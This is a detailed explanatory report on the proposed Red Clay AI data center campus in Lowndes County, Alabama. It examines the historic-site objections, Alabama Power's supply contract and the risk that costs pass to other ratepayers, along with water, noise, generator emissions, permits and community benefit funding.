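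The email's condition about existing land use is even harder to reconcile with what the company does. The Lowndes site is timberland and farmland, and in Georgia, Cloverleaf had needed the county to change the land's permitted use. Taken literally, the condition would rule out almost every large rural site, the kind a company like Cloverleaf looks for.

Its project in Port Washington, Wisconsin, is further along. OpenAI, Oracle and the data center company Vantage announced in October 2025 that they would build on the roughly 2,000-acre campus. Yellowhammer News wrote in April 2026 that neither this campus nor the Georgia site had a named tenant, which was out of date for Wisconsin. Many residents fought the Wisconsin project at city meetings, but the council approved it and construction went ahead.

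Cloverleaf's record in Port Washington suggests that it will continue over residents' objections if it has the votes of local officials. It got those votes in Lowndes in October, and the approvals stand unless a judge overturns them. The decision whether to leave may also now be Lambda's, and Lambda never promised to stay away from communities that don't want it.

### The Selma-to-Montgomery march

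Many opponents object specifically to the location. The 1965 march that went past the site helped persuade Congress to adopt the Voting Rights Act. Everett noted that when the march began, Lowndes County had a Black majority but no registered Black voters.

On the night of March 23, after a day of walking in the rain, the marchers camped on the farm of Robert Gardner, a Black farmer. Volunteers spread hay over the mud, and students from Tuskegee Institute brought dinner. According to the National Park Service, white neighbors first tried to bribe the Gardners not to host the marchers. When that failed, the family received threats of violence, and someone cut the farm's phone and power lines.

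Reports disagree about how close the farm is to the site. Everett and Blevins say half a mile, Bethune and Baratta less than a mile, and Inside Climate News just over a mile. All could be right, because a square of 800 acres is about 1.1 miles across, so a farm half a mile from its edge would be just over a mile from its center. What marchers' descendants and visitors would see from the farm depends less on the exact distance than on where Lambda puts the buildings, how tall they are and how many trees it leaves standing.

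The family of Bob Mants, a Lowndes County civil rights organizer for whom the local stretch of Highway 80 is named, wrote to the commissioners to oppose the project. They called Lowndes "sacred ground in the history of this nation" and argued that poor, rural places too often become "sacrifice zones" for environmental harm. They see the project as repeating the way powerful people have long treated the county.

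Supporters could point out that Highway 80 already has an industrial site, the plastics plant in Burkville that is about to close. Opponents see that plant as a reason not to build the data center, since federal officials fined it after finding cancer-causing emissions, as Bethune and Baratta recount.

Lambda's planned setbacks, buffers and shielded lighting could make the campus less visible from the road and the farm, but they don't address the objections of people who think a data center is wrong for this place however it looks.

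Heritage law gives opponents little help. Highway 80 is part of a National Historic Trail that Congress created in 1996, but that status doesn't let the National Park Service control construction on private land beside the route. The Gardner farm has been on the National Register of Historic Places since 2023. A listing can help a property's owner get grants or tax credits, but it doesn't restrict what private owners do with their own money, either on the listed property or on neighboring land.

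A federal permit or federal funding would change this somewhat, because Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act requires a federal agency to consider a project's effects on historic places before approving or paying for it. If Lambda had to fill protected streams or wetlands, for example, it would need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which would have to carry out this review. The review could lead to changes in the layout or more screening, and it could delay construction. But the Corps often examines only the area around the affected water, and it can approve a project that harms a historic place after consulting the interested parties.

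Alabama has no general law against building near a historic site either. Everett reported, citing unnamed sources, that at least one state lawmaker is preparing a bill to ban data centers near the trail. The legislature's next regular session starts in early March 2027, and Lambda hopes to begin construction by the end of that month, which would leave lawmakers less than a month to pass a ban first.

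## Getting a gigawatt of electricity

Lambda can't run the campus without a supply contract from Alabama Power. The Alabama Public Service Commission (PSC), the state agency that regulates the utility, must approve that contract. Gallagher reported that approval was still pending when Lambda announced the campus in November 2026. The contract will largely determine whether households and small businesses pay for some of the campus's electricity, though the public may never see its prices.

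### How a very large customer connects

A customer starts by telling the utility how many megawatts it wants, where it wants them and how quickly its use will grow. Developers often request more than they end up using, because asking costs little compared with building. By August, Cloverleaf had said publicly that it wanted 1,500 MW, according to Inside Climate News' *Proposed Data Centers Could Use More Electricity*.

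The utility's engineers then add the campus to a computer model of the grid. They look for lines and transformers that would overload, on an ordinary day or after the sudden loss of a line or a power plant. They also check whether the utility has enough power plants for the hours of highest demand. AI campuses need extra study because thousands of chips can start or stop work at once, which makes demand jump or drop within seconds.

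The study produces a list of upgrades to build. Some are on the site, such as substations and the short lines that feed them. Others can be many miles away, where an existing line would overload. A high-voltage line already crosses the Lowndes site, but one line probably isn't enough. A 230-kilovolt circuit, a common size in Alabama, typically carries several hundred megawatts, and engineers have to plan for any single circuit failing. Alabama Power promises in *Data Center Facts for Alabama Communities* that no data center will connect until the studies are complete and the utility has planned or built the upgrades.

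The utility and the customer can sign a preliminary agreement that lets the utility start designing and ordering equipment, with money from the customer as security. The full supply contract then sets how much capacity the utility reserves, for how many years and at what price. The price usually combines a charge for reserved capacity with a charge for each kilowatt-hour used. The contract also sets the collateral the customer must post and a minimum bill, which the customer owes even if it uses little power.

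### What the PSC must approve

The Alabama Legislature's *SB270* (2026), a new state law, has covered data centers of 150 MW or more since October 1, 2026. Red Clay would be at least six times that threshold. Under the law, a contract is in the public interest if the PSC determines that its price and terms are "expected to" recover the incremental costs of serving the data center from the data center itself and "promote positive benefits" for the utility's other retail customers. Incremental costs are those the utility would not have without the contract, including generation, transmission, fuel and taxes.

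The benefits test is loose enough that the PSC could approve a contract that lowers nobody's bill, because a more efficient power system or economic growth in the surrounding community counts as a benefit, as do lower costs for other customers. The law mentions minimum terms, upfront payments, collateral and minimum payments but sets no figure for any of them. The test also depends only on what the PSC expects when it approves the contract, and the law doesn't require anyone to check years later whether the expectation was right.

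The PSC staff reviews the complete contract and can ask for changes. The state attorney general's office also gets a complete copy, and the public gets one with the confidential parts blacked out, as Alabama Power's *How are data center agreements reviewed* explains. The contract takes effect without a vote unless the PSC rejects it within a set period, which was 10 days until the PSC extended it to 45 in July 2026. For contracts under the new law, the PSC first proposed 60 days, according to its *Generic Proceeding to Establish a Process for Consideration of Contracts* (2026).

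The attorney general's office wanted the commissioners to vote on these contracts (News From The States, *Alabama Attorney General’s Office wants public PSC vote on data center contracts*, 2026). The office argued that automatic approval, which the PSC has used since 1996, may have been illegal all along. The PSC's October rules require more public disclosure but still let large projects through without a vote (Pillion, *Alabama Sets Stricter Data Center Rules. But There’s a Loophole*, 2026).

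It is unclear whether Alabama Power had filed a contract for Red Clay by early December. The Energy and Policy Institute, a group that monitors utilities, counted at least three data center contracts filed between June and August (*Alabama Power promises data center protections*, 2026). One was for a Meta subsidiary, one for an affiliate of Nebius, another AI cloud company, and one for Woostor LLC, whose owner is not publicly known. The Woostor contract is probably not for Red Clay. Alabama Power filed it on August 14, so the 45 days ended in September, but Lambda was still waiting for approval in November.

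If Alabama Power filed in mid-December, a 45-to-60-day deadline would fall between late January and mid-February, before Lambda plans to start construction. A later filing would go to a PSC restructured by a law passed this year. The law expands the commission from three members to seven after 2026 and gives much of its control over its agenda to a new state energy secretary, whom the next governor will appoint, Inside Climate News reported.

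The filing may appear under an unfamiliar company name, since the customer could be Sandstone Cliffs DevCo or a new Lambda subsidiary. The public copy may not show whether the campus gets 1,000 MW or 1,500 MW, because Alabama Power blacked out the capacity, length, minimum bill and price in all three contracts filed over the summer.

### How much electricity the campus would use

At a full gigawatt around the clock, the campus would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Alabama Power's retail customers have recently bought roughly 50 TWh a year, so the campus would add more than a sixth to the utility's retail sales. At 1.5 GW it would use about 13 TWh, equal to about a quarter of current sales. Actual use would be somewhat lower, because data centers rarely run at their maximum all the time. At an average of 85 percent of its maximum, a one-gigawatt campus would use about 7.4 TWh a year.

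The utility's highest hourly demand is roughly 12 GW, so the campus would add about 8 percent to the peak. Its share of the year's energy would be twice as large because a data center uses nearly as much power at 3 a.m. in April as on a freezing January morning, when Alabama's electric heaters are running.

Other data centers would draw on the same power plants. Alabama Power's parent, Southern Company, told investors in the summer that Alabama Power had contracts for 4 GW of data centers, including about 3 GW added in one quarter, according to the Energy and Policy Institute. The 4 GW equals a third of the utility's peak. *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW* (Lutz, 2026) reported that Southern had 17 GW of large customers under contract across all its utilities. It isn't clear whether either total includes Red Clay.

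### Which power plants would supply it

Neither company appears to have named a plant that would supply Red Clay. A utility normally serves customers from all its plants together, and Alabama Power also exchanges power with Southern's other utilities. The important question is therefore which plants Alabama Power would add because of the campus.

In 2025, Alabama Power paid $622 million for Lindsay Hill, a natural gas plant in Billingsley, to supply data centers. The Alabama Reflector reported that the utility expected a surge in demand from them. Lindsay Hill can produce nearly 900 MW, almost enough for Red Clay, but the other data centers under contract need several times that. The plant was already running, so the purchase gave Alabama Power more electricity without adding any to the region's supply.

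Further capacity will cost more. Alabama Power paid about $700 million per gigawatt for Lindsay Hill, while Southern's chief financial officer estimates that each gigawatt needed for data centers now requires roughly $2 billion of new capital. In February 2026 the Department of Energy announced $26.5 billion in loans to Southern's subsidiaries Alabama Power and Georgia Power for more than 16 GW of new or upgraded capacity. The loans should save Southern over $300 million a year in interest, according to the department's *The Energy Department is Lowering Electricity Costs in Georgia and Alabama*.

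Solar farms could supply a small part of Red Clay's electricity. Two farms in Baldwin County, totaling 260 MW, will generate power on behalf of Meta's Montgomery campus (Knowles 2026, *Building Alabama*). In Alabama's climate they might produce 0.6 TWh a year, about 7 percent of what Red Clay would use, and none at night. Most of Red Clay's additional electricity would therefore probably come from gas.

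Turbine makers have long waiting lists, so a gas plant ordered now is unlikely to be ready by late 2028, when Lambda wants its first buildings running. Alabama Power would have to serve those buildings from existing plants or buy power from other companies. It would also need PSC approval for any new plant, separately from the contract with Lambda.

Lambda could make its campus easier to supply by agreeing to use less power at peak times. OpenAI's contract for its 3.2 GW campus in Georgia includes 1 GW of flexible demand, the first such term in a Southern data center contract, Lutz reported. If Lambda accepted the same proportion, Alabama Power would need to supply about 690 MW of a one-gigawatt campus at the peak. That could postpone building part of a new plant, but Lambda would have to pause some computing or find other power during those hours.

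### How costs could reach other customers

Lambda has promised to use "upfront financial commitments" to pay the full cost of the power and grid infrastructure serving the campus. The promise is strong for some costs but weak for others.

Charging Lambda for the costs it causes works best for **grid equipment**. If a substation serves only Red Clay, Alabama Power can bill Lambda before building it. The costs of upgrades farther away are harder to assign. If the utility rebuilds a 50-year-old line that needed replacing soon anyway, it has to decide how much of the cost is due to Lambda, and the PSC has to trust or check its answer.

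**Power plants** cost far more. At Southern's estimate of $2 billion per gigawatt, Lambda's share would exceed the $1.5 billion it raised in its November 2025 funding round, so Lambda is unlikely to pay for a plant in advance. "Upfront financial commitments" probably means a deposit, a bank's letter of credit or a guarantee, with the actual payments spread over the life of the contract.

If those payments fall short, Alabama Power can collect the rest through its rates. Rate CNP adds the cost of approved new plants to customers' bills, and Rate RSE adjusts prices to keep the company's profit within a permitted range.

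The Alabama Public Service Commission's *Alabama's Data Center Boom* (2026) maintains that data centers must pay for any additional resources they need. Yet Alabama Power bought the Lindsay Hill plant largely for data centers and asked to charge ordinary customers for it, adding $3.32 a month to an average bill. The utility could answer that the plant serves everyone and that data center revenue will offset the charge. That may be true, but customers can't check it while the contract prices are secret.

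Fuel is an ongoing cost, so an upfront payment can't cover it. Alabama Power recovers fuel costs through a separate part of its rates, Rate ECR. If the utility has to run more expensive plants for Red Clay and spreads the cost over all customers, other bills rise. For example, if fuel now averages $25 per megawatt-hour over 50 TWh and the extra 8.76 TWh costs $32 per megawatt-hour, the average rises to about $26, and a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month pays about $1 more. The contract can prevent this by charging Lambda the cost of the extra fuel its demand requires instead of the average fuel cost. SB270 counts fuel as an incremental cost, so the PSC has grounds to require this.

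The largest risk is that the customer leaves early. A gas plant can run for 40 years, but Alabama Power describes its data center contracts only as lasting "more than a decade". If the utility spread the cost of a $2 billion plant evenly over 40 years and Lambda left after 15, $1.25 billion would remain unpaid. A higher price could pay off the plant within the contract. Alabama Power argues similarly that its other customers don't care whether a contract lasts 15 or 20 years if the price is adjusted to match. The argument is sound, but it depends on the price, which the public can't see.

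Minimum bills protect other customers if Lambda stays but uses less power than it planned. Alabama Power told the PSC that data centers pay for at least 80 percent of the capacity they reserve. On a 1,000 MW contract, Lambda would owe the capacity charge on 800 MW even if half the campus stood empty. On a 1,500 MW contract, it would owe the charge on 1,200 MW, which is more than the campus it has priced would use. Lambda therefore has a good reason to sign for less than Cloverleaf requested or to add capacity in stages.

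Alabama's general terms resemble those in other states, but the other states' terms are easier to verify. Indiana Michigan Power and AEP Ohio publish theirs in rate schedules that apply to every large data center. In Michigan, regulators approved much of Consumers Energy's proposal for 15-year contracts, with some significant changes, CBS News reported. Alabama Power's proposed rate schedule had no minimum term or minimum percentage.

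| Utility | Contract length | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana Michigan Power | At least 12 years | 80 percent |
| AEP Ohio | Up to 12 years | 85 percent |
| Consumers Energy, Michigan | 15 years, as proposed | Due even if the data center closes |
| Alabama Power | "More than a decade" | At least 80 percent |

The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents the state's households, warned that data centers could get a utility to add capacity and then abandon it if the market changed (WYSU, 2025). Other customers might still use an abandoned plant, and Alabama Power could probably sell some of the power elsewhere. But if Lambda left because demand for AI computing had collapsed, other data centers might leave at the same time.

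A minimum bill also helps only if the company that owes it can pay. Meta can pay for an empty building for years, but Lambda is much smaller and would be deeply in debt if it borrowed most of the cost of the campus. If Lambda went bankrupt, Alabama Power could take the collateral but might recover little of the remaining payments. The risk grows if Lambda signs through a subsidiary that owns only the campus, unless Lambda itself guarantees the payments. For Red Clay, the amount of collateral may matter more than the length of the contract. Alabama Power blacked out the collateral amount in the contract for a 300 MW data center in Birmingham.

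### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Lambda and Alabama Power have signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which companies promise that ordinary customers won't pay to power new AI data centers. Alabama Power joined in July 2026 (Yaffee, 2026, *Alabama Power signs on to President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge*).

The pledge is voluntary, and a household that thought either company had broken it would have little basis for suing. The PSC, not the White House, regulates what Alabama Power's retail customers pay. The federal government could embarrass a company that broke the pledge, and perhaps treat it less favorably in other dealings, but neither would lower customers' bills.

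The signed promise can still be useful before the PSC approves the contract. Customer groups can cite it when asking the PSC to require matching terms, such as enough collateral to pay off any plant built for the campus. Alabama Power can enforce those terms against Lambda once they are in an approved contract.

### Whether data centers lower or raise bills

A utility has large fixed costs, such as existing lines and power plants, which hardly change when it sells more electricity. A big new customer can pay part of them. Other customers gain if:

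What Lambda pays > what it costs to serve Lambda

The difference between what the campus pays and what it costs to serve can be small compared with the total bill. At an assumed price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, 8.76 TWh would bring Alabama Power about $613 million a year. If serving the campus cost 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, other customers would be $44 million a year better off. At 7.5 cents, they would be $44 million worse off. A half-cent error in the utility's forecast could turn a benefit into a loss, which is why critics care about the blacked-out prices. *Alabama’s New Data Center Rules Still Leave Customers in the Dark* (Pillion, 2026) quotes Monika Gerhart of the Gulf States Renewable Energy Industries Association as saying "The numbers that matter most are still secret" about the new rules.

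Alabama Power's best evidence is the $160 million rate cut it will make in January 2027, mainly because of revenue from large data centers (Everett, 2026, *Data center revenue drove a $160 million rate cut*). A home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month will save a little over $50 a year. The company also promised to keep the rate at or below the new level through 2028.

*Alabama Power Announces $160 Million Rate Decrease for 2027* (Pillion, 2026) reported that one watchdog group credits a federal tax cut, rather than data center revenue, for the decrease. Federal tax credits were already going to help in 2027. A year before it announced the decrease, Alabama Power (2025) asked the PSC for permission to use credits from its nuclear plants to offset 2027 costs. Data center revenue could still be the main reason for the decrease, but the $160 million doesn't measure the effect of that revenue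 alone.

The timing also favors the utility's case. Data centers that connect now can use capacity Alabama Power already has, so they start paying before the costs of many new plants come due. Red Clay would connect later, after other data centers had taken much of the spare capacity. The 2027 cut is good evidence that early data centers can help other customers, but weaker evidence that a later one like Red Clay would.

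Alabama Power's residential customers already pay the highest average bills in the nation, according to Inside Climate News, which also reported that the company's second-quarter profit rose 15 percent in a year, to $437 million. The PSC had agreed to freeze rates through 2027, but Energy Alabama, a clean energy group, called the freeze a "delay tactic" because it postponed the Lindsay Hill charge until 2028.

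Evidence from nearby states doesn't show whether data centers raise other customers' bills. Everett contrasts Alabama's cut with an increase that North Carolina regulators approved for Duke Energy, which adds $6.53 to $9.62 a month to a typical bill in January 2027. Fuel prices, storms and old plants also affect rates, so the comparison shows little about data centers. In Georgia, regulators approved 9,885 MW of new supply in December 2025, mostly for large customers, under an agreement meant to keep the cost off existing customers' bills, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025). Most of that capacity is too new to show whether the agreement works.

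The Lindsay Hill charge may take effect in 2028. It would add $3.32 a month to the bill for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, canceling about three-quarters of the January 2027 saving. Alabama Power has promised not to raise the reduced rate in 2028, so it would have to delay the charge again, offset it with other money, or argue that the promise doesn't cover that part of the bill.

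## Limits on water use, noise and light, and money for the community

Nearly all the electricity Alabama Power delivers to the campus would turn into heat, which Lambda would have to remove. Its choice of cooling equipment will largely determine how much water the campus uses and how much noise the neighbors hear.

Local governments elsewhere often class data centers as an industrial use that needs a special permit, then attach setbacks, noise limits and water restrictions, according to *Before Breaking Ground*, the Federation of American Scientists' guide for local officials. Lowndes County has no zoning, so it can't do that. Its limits come from the development agreement, a contract that the commission approved in October along with the tax abatement.

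### Where the heat goes

The liquid in Lambda's closed loop, usually water with some antifreeze, would carry heat from the chips out of the building, cool down and return. It can circulate for years, like the coolant in a car.

The loop only moves the heat, though, and equipment outside still has to get rid of it in one of two main ways. Fans can blow air over chillers or large radiators called dry coolers, or a cooling tower can evaporate water, which takes much less electricity but uses up the water. A data center can have a closed loop inside and cooling towers outside, so "closed-loop cooling" doesn't by itself guarantee low water use.

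The amount of water makes the difference clear. Evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 million joules, and a campus that draws 1 GW produces a billion joules of heat every second. Removing all of it by evaporation would take:

1 billion joules × 86,400 seconds = 86.4 trillion joules a day

86.4 trillion ÷ 2.4 million = 36 million kilograms of water, or about 9.5 million gallons a day

Figures from an Atlanta data center campus roughly agree. Its 168 MW of waterless cooling should save nearly 664 million gallons a year compared with conventional data centers, according to Mission Critical's *Brownfield site transformed into thriving digital hub in Atlanta*. At that rate, a gigawatt campus would save 10.8 million gallons a day. This figure may be higher partly because cooling towers must also drain some water to flush out the minerals that evaporation leaves behind.

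Inside Climate News reported that Cloverleaf has asked the Pintlala Water System, a small rural utility, for up to 100,000 gallons a day. Evaporating that much water would remove only about 10 MW of heat, or 1 percent of the total. If Lambda keeps to that amount and has no other source of water, it can't rely on cooling towers and would have to release the other 99 percent into the air through dry coolers and chillers.

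Jeff Berry, a county resident who spent 36 years building and managing data centers, doesn't believe the figure. (He shares a surname with Cloverleaf's chief executive, David Berry.) He told Black Belt News Network that the campus would use two to five million gallons a day from the Alabama River or wells. Evaporating that much water would remove between a fifth and a half of the campus's heat, so his estimate fits a campus that uses cooling towers on only some buildings or for only part of the year. A Michigan township's *Data Center FAQ* (2026) gives a similar range, 2 to 3.6 million gallons a day, for a project with one open-loop building and two that use closed loops or forced air.

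Berry's estimate is plausible for that kind of design, but his claim that closed-loop cooling is rare and experimental is less convincing. The Atlanta campus uses antifreeze loops and air-cooled chillers, and its liquid-cooled version can handle racks of up to 200 kilowatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *Edged Data Centers Opens First Ultra-Efficient North American Data Center in Atlanta*. Atlanta's summers are nearly as hot as Montgomery's. Berry also expected as many as a million refrigerator-sized machines at Red Clay, but a one-gigawatt campus would need five or six thousand racks.

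It is unclear why a dry-cooled campus would need even 100,000 gallons a day. A closed-loop project in Iron County, Utah, is expected to use 12.75 acre-feet a year for about 670 employees, according to the county's *Iron County Data Center Q&A Response*. That is 17 gallons per employee per day. At that rate, 300 people at Red Clay would use about 5,000 gallons a day. The Utah project also needs about 8 acre-feet, or 2.6 million gallons, to fill its cooling system once.

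Cloverleaf may have asked for a generous maximum. Lambda could use some of the rest for cleaning, humidity control and filling the loops, or to evaporate water during the hottest hours. Evaporating 100,000 gallons over four hours would remove about 60 MW of heat, enough to help on a hot afternoon.

That is still a lot of water for a small utility. At 100 gallons per person per day, it would supply a thousand people, a tenth of the county's population. In Marketplace's *Wary of data center health impacts, some rural Alabamians are fighting back* (2026), Sarah Allen, Cloverleaf's vice president of development, says the existing water system can serve the site. NRDC disagrees and says the county doesn't have enough safe surplus water even for its residents. Pintlala's spare capacity on a dry August day would be a better test of whether the system can serve the site than its yearly average.

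Alabama requires large water users to register, so Lambda would have to do so if it planned to take much more water from a river or its own wells. A filing for millions of gallons a day would be strong evidence that the design had changed.

### What dry cooling costs on a hot day

Dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity. A dry cooler can't make liquid colder than the air around it, so on a 98-degree afternoon the liquid might return to the chips at 110 degrees. Some recent liquid-cooled chips can run with coolant that warm. Equipment that requires colder liquid or cool air needs chillers, which become less efficient as the weather gets hotter.

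Lambda's budget would pay for about 870 MW of IT power. In very hot weather, an air-cooled chiller might remove three units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses. If chillers had to handle all the heat from the computers, they would need:

870 MW ÷ 3 = 290 MW

The campus would then draw 1,160 MW, more than the planned gigawatt, even before counting fans and pumps. If dry coolers removed three-quarters of the heat, the chillers would need only about 73 MW, and the campus would stay under a gigawatt. So the plan works best if Lambda buys racks that can be cooled with warm liquid. Otherwise, Lambda would need to reserve more power or slow down some computers on the hottest afternoons, when Alabama households are also running their air conditioners.

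Power plants use water too. A modern gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, so generating a full gigawatt for a day would take about 4.8 million gallons. That is nearly 50 times what Cloverleaf has asked Pintlala to supply, though it would come from rivers near the power plants.

### Returning the water through N-Drip

Lambda plans to work with the irrigation company N-Drip to help local farmers save water and to return at least as much water as the campus uses, Gallagher reported. N-Drip makes drip irrigation systems that run on gravity. Farmers who switch to them from flooding their fields can often grow the same crop with much less water.

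Lambda would help a farmer use less water and count the water saved against its own use. Calling this a "return" is generous, because Lambda wouldn't put any water back into Pintlala's pipes.

At 100,000 gallons a day, the campus would use 36.5 million gallons a year, or 112 acre-feet, which is a manageable amount. If drip irrigation saved six inches of water per acre each year, Lambda would need about 225 acres of suitable fields to save that much. With full evaporative cooling, it would need more than 21,000 acres, so the promise is realistic only if the campus is dry-cooled.

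Finding even 225 acres nearby could be difficult, because the Montgomery area gets around 50 inches of rain a year and many Alabama farmers don't irrigate. Installing drip lines on a rain-fed field would increase water use, even if it improved the harvest. Lambda could find flooded or heavily irrigated fields elsewhere in Alabama, but savings there wouldn't help a well in Lowndes County.

Counting a farm's entire reduction in water use as savings would exaggerate the benefit, because some of the water poured on a flooded field soaks back into the ground or runs into a stream, where someone else can use it. A credible program would meter the same fields before and after, subtract that return flow, count only savings from the sources that supply Pintlala, and publish the results. Lambda may do all of this, but its announcement describes a planned partnership and gives no acreage or method.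 Lambda probably also doesn't count the water that power plants use.

### Noise

The promise to limit water use makes the promise to limit noise harder to keep, because dry coolers need many fans, which run fastest in hot weather, and chillers add compressor noise.

Cloverleaf promises to keep noise to 55 decibels, roughly the level of a coffee maker or a conversation, Marketplace reported. That won't damage anyone's hearing but can disturb sleep. The report doesn't specify whether the limit applies at the property line or at the nearest house, or whether it covers an average or the loudest moment. Other places set their limits more precisely:

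| Place | Day | Night | Measured at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Clay, as promised | 55 decibels | No separate limit reported | Not specified |
| Rush County, Indiana | 60 | 45 | Property line |
| Linn Valley, Kansas (draft) | 55 | 45 | Nearest home |
| Columbiana, Alabama | 67 | 57, also on weekends | Not specified |

The figures come from Rush County, Indiana (2026), the City of Linn Valley and Alabama Power. Cloverleaf's limit is stricter than Columbiana's at all hours, but at night it is 10 decibels looser than the other two, which matters because a data center runs all night. An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound power, and most people hear it as about twice as loud.

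Outdoors, sound from a compact source drops by only about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If nothing stood in the way, a bank of chillers that produces 75 decibels at 100 feet would produce 55 at 1,000 feet and 45 at about 3,200 feet.

The houses nearest a proposed data center in Hawesville, Kentucky, are at least that far from its buildings, according to Justified DataPower's *Raylan Data Center Noise Summary Report* (2026). Some houses would be closer at Red Clay. Linda Hall, 85, lives less than a hundred yards from the site, Marketplace reported. She moved there after a plastics plant bought her previous property 40 years ago. Even if Lambda clustered the buildings in the middle of a square 800-acre site, they would be only about 2,000 feet from the boundary. Lambda would probably need quieter fans, sound walls or both to limit nighttime noise to 45 decibels.

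Jeff Berry predicts a "magnetic frequency" hum that carries for miles. Transformers and fans do hum, and low-pitched sound travels farther than high-pitched sound, but the hum is ordinary sound, not magnetism. His concern points to a weakness in many noise limits. Regulators usually measure noise in A-weighted decibels (dBA), which give less weight to low frequencies because human ears are less sensitive to them. A data center can meet a 55 dBA limit and still produce an annoying hum, so a good agreement would limit low-frequency noise separately.

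### Setbacks and light

Lambda has promised setbacks and planted or open buffers around the campus, but Gallagher's report of the announcement gives no distances. Linn Valley's draft would keep large data centers at least 1,000 feet from homes. A developer in Kansas told KVOE that other jurisdictions typically require 200 to 250 feet for main buildings and 300 to 500 feet for exposed generators and cooling equipment.

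Red Clay seems to have room for the stricter standard. On a square 800-acre site, a 1,000-foot setback along the entire boundary would leave about 350 acres for construction, five times the total floor space in Cloverleaf's plan. The real site would be harder to work with because it isn't a perfect square and a 500-kilovolt line crosses it. Still, Lambda would struggle to argue that it lacks space for a large setback, unless it also wants to reserve land for the expansion to 1.5 GW.

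Light is the easiest of these effects to control. Lambda plans to follow guidelines from DarkSky, an organization that campaigns against light pollution. The guidelines call for shielded, downward-facing lamps with warm colors, no brighter than people need. Neighbors could check most of this from the road. Light pollution may be worse during construction, which could last five years, because crews working at night use floodlights.

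### Backup generators

Generators would be the loudest equipment on the site and the main source of air pollution. The Kansas developer put their noise at 85 to 100 decibels at the source. They normally run only during outages and tests, but with several hundred of them, tests would be frequent. If Lambda had 400 generators and ran each one for an hour a month, two or three would be running at any time during normal working hours. Rush County allows tests only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., with 48 hours' notice to adjacent owners.

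Diesel exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. NRDC's Rob Friedman told Marketplace that Lowndes already has higher rates of asthma and heart disease, and that the campus would add to that burden. Occasional tests of well-maintained engines would expose neighbors to far less exhaust than a diesel plant that ran every day. The greater risk is that the generators would run through a long outage, or that the operator would use them to relieve the grid when electricity is scarce. If Lambda agrees to draw less power from the grid at peak times, residents should want to know whether it would pause computing or burn diesel.

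Federal standards allow large emergency diesel engines to emit about 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, generating a full gigawatt would release about seven tons an hour, reaching 250 tons after roughly 35 hours. A site like this generally counts as a major new source of pollution, and needs a much more demanding permit, if it emits that much in a year. Lambda would probably accept a limit on operating hours or install cleaner engines to stay below the threshold.

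### What the development agreement binds

Cloverleaf told Everett that the agreement's standards are legally binding, but the company has publicly been much clearer about what they cover than about their terms. The reported noise limit is 55 decibels. Cloverleaf requested 100,000 gallons of water from Pintlala, but that amount isn't necessarily a limit in the contract.

The October packet for the commissioners, on the project's website, is a good place to look for the details. A limit is much less useful if it doesn't specify where and how to measure. A county of about ten thousand people is unlikely to employ an acoustic engineer to do the measuring, so the best protection would be an independent consultant whom Lambda pays and the commission chooses. Alabama Power notes that Fairfax County, Virginia, requires noise studies before and after construction. The first study matters because it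 records how quiet the place was.

Everett's account includes no penalty for a breach. Contracts of this kind often give the company written notice and a period to fix the problem. If this agreement provides only that, the county might have to sue and prove its losses, which would be difficult for something like lost sleep. A daily fine would work better, and suspending part of the tax abatement would work better still because the county could act without first collecting any money.

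As with the investment promise, whether the limits bind Lambda depends on the contract's wording and the transfer paperwork. The parties can also record some obligations against the land. A model agreement from the NAACP binds successors and also bars either party from transferring its obligations without the other's written consent. A similar clause in Lowndes would have given the commission a chance to examine Lambda before accepting it.

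If a judge voids the October approval in the pending lawsuits, Lambda could lose its tax abatement, but the county could also lose its contractual limits. Without zoning, neighbors would depend mainly on state and federal permits and on nuisance law, which lets people sue over serious interference with the use of their property. Opponents presumably hope that Lambda wouldn't build without the abatement, or that the new commission could negotiate stricter terms.

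### Environmental permits

The development agreement doesn't replace state and federal permits. The Alabama Department of Environmental Management, or ADEM, handles most of them.

| Permit | Agency | When Lambda would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Air | ADEM | Before installing the generators |
| Construction stormwater | ADEM | Before clearing an acre or more |
| Wetlands and streams | Army Corps of Engineers | If construction would fill federally protected waters |
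| Water quality certification | ADEM | Together with a Corps permit |
| Wastewater | ADEM or the Alabama Department of Public Health | Before discharging to a stream or building a large septic system |

The stormwater permit comes first. Rain can wash large amounts of mud off 800 acres of bare clay, so builders have to plan barriers and settling ponds. ADEM covers most construction under a general permit, and builders can usually get that coverage quickly. A filing under the name of Lambda, Cloverleaf or Sandstone Cliffs DevCo would be one of the first signs that construction was near.

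The air permit is more likely to cause delay. If ADEM treats the generators as a major source, its review can take up to a year, and Lambda hopes to start construction by the end of March 2027. Limiting the generators' hours should shorten the review.

The type of Army Corps of Engineers permit Lambda would need depends on how much wetland its layout fills. Filling half an acre or less often qualifies for a general permit, while filling a larger area usually requires an individual review with public comment. Lambda may be able to arrange the buildings around any wetlands.

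### The $10 million for the community

Lambda and Cloverleaf are funding a $10 million community benefits agreement with the Central Alabama Community Foundation, a charity that distributes grants. Developers often sign such agreements directly with residents' groups, which can then enforce them. Because this agreement is with the foundation, a church or neighborhood group that wanted more money might have no right to sue for it.

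In the spring, Cloverleaf pledged "up to" $10 million, with $1 million at the start and the other $9 million as development advanced, Black Belt News Network reported. By mid-October, the company had put in the first $1 million and the foundation had distributed more than $150,000, Everett reported. Recipients included fire departments in the county and nonprofits such as Hope Inspired Ministries. The rest of the pledge depends on project milestones, which his report doesn't list. If Lambda cancels the campus, the county may not receive most of the $10 million.

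In late November, the project announced a $500,000 grant for septic systems, the first half of a $1 million commitment to household wastewater. It is unclear whether this money is part of the $10 million. Blevins described the grant as part of the project's "broader community benefits initiative", but when Lambda announced the campus, it listed wastewater as something it might support in addition to the agreement. If the grant counts toward the $10 million, the project has paid or awarded at least $650,000 of it.

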